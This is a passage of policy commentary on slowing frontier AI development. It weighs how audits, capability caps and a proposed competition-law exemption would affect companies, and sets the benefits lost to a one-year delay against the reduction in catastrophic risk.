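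Whether incumbents gain depends on the rule. Mandatory audits that cost every developer $20 million a year would favour large companies, because they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion and 20% from one with $100 million. A cap on capability has the opposite effect, because it stops the leader while others catch up, and a waiting period most hurts the company with the best model. The most suspect part of Amodei's plan is an exemption from competition law, which would let companies agree among themselves on how fast to improve their products. A government could reduce this danger by setting the limit itself and publishing its reasons.

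Finally, slowing AI would make people wait longer for its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing down could delay new medicines and abundant robotic labour. They recommend starting now to prepare the means to slow down, without yet deciding to use them. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, accepts that people should stay in charge of building AI but warns that fear of self-improvement may lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI.

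A limit on new models wouldn't take away existing ones, and doctors and scientists could go on finding new uses for them. We would lose only what more capable systems would have added during the delay. If those systems would do the same amount of good every year for a century, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of it. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. The required reduction is small, but people who die during that year would never benefit from the new systems, and the delay wouldn't lower the risk unless companies used it to make their systems safer.
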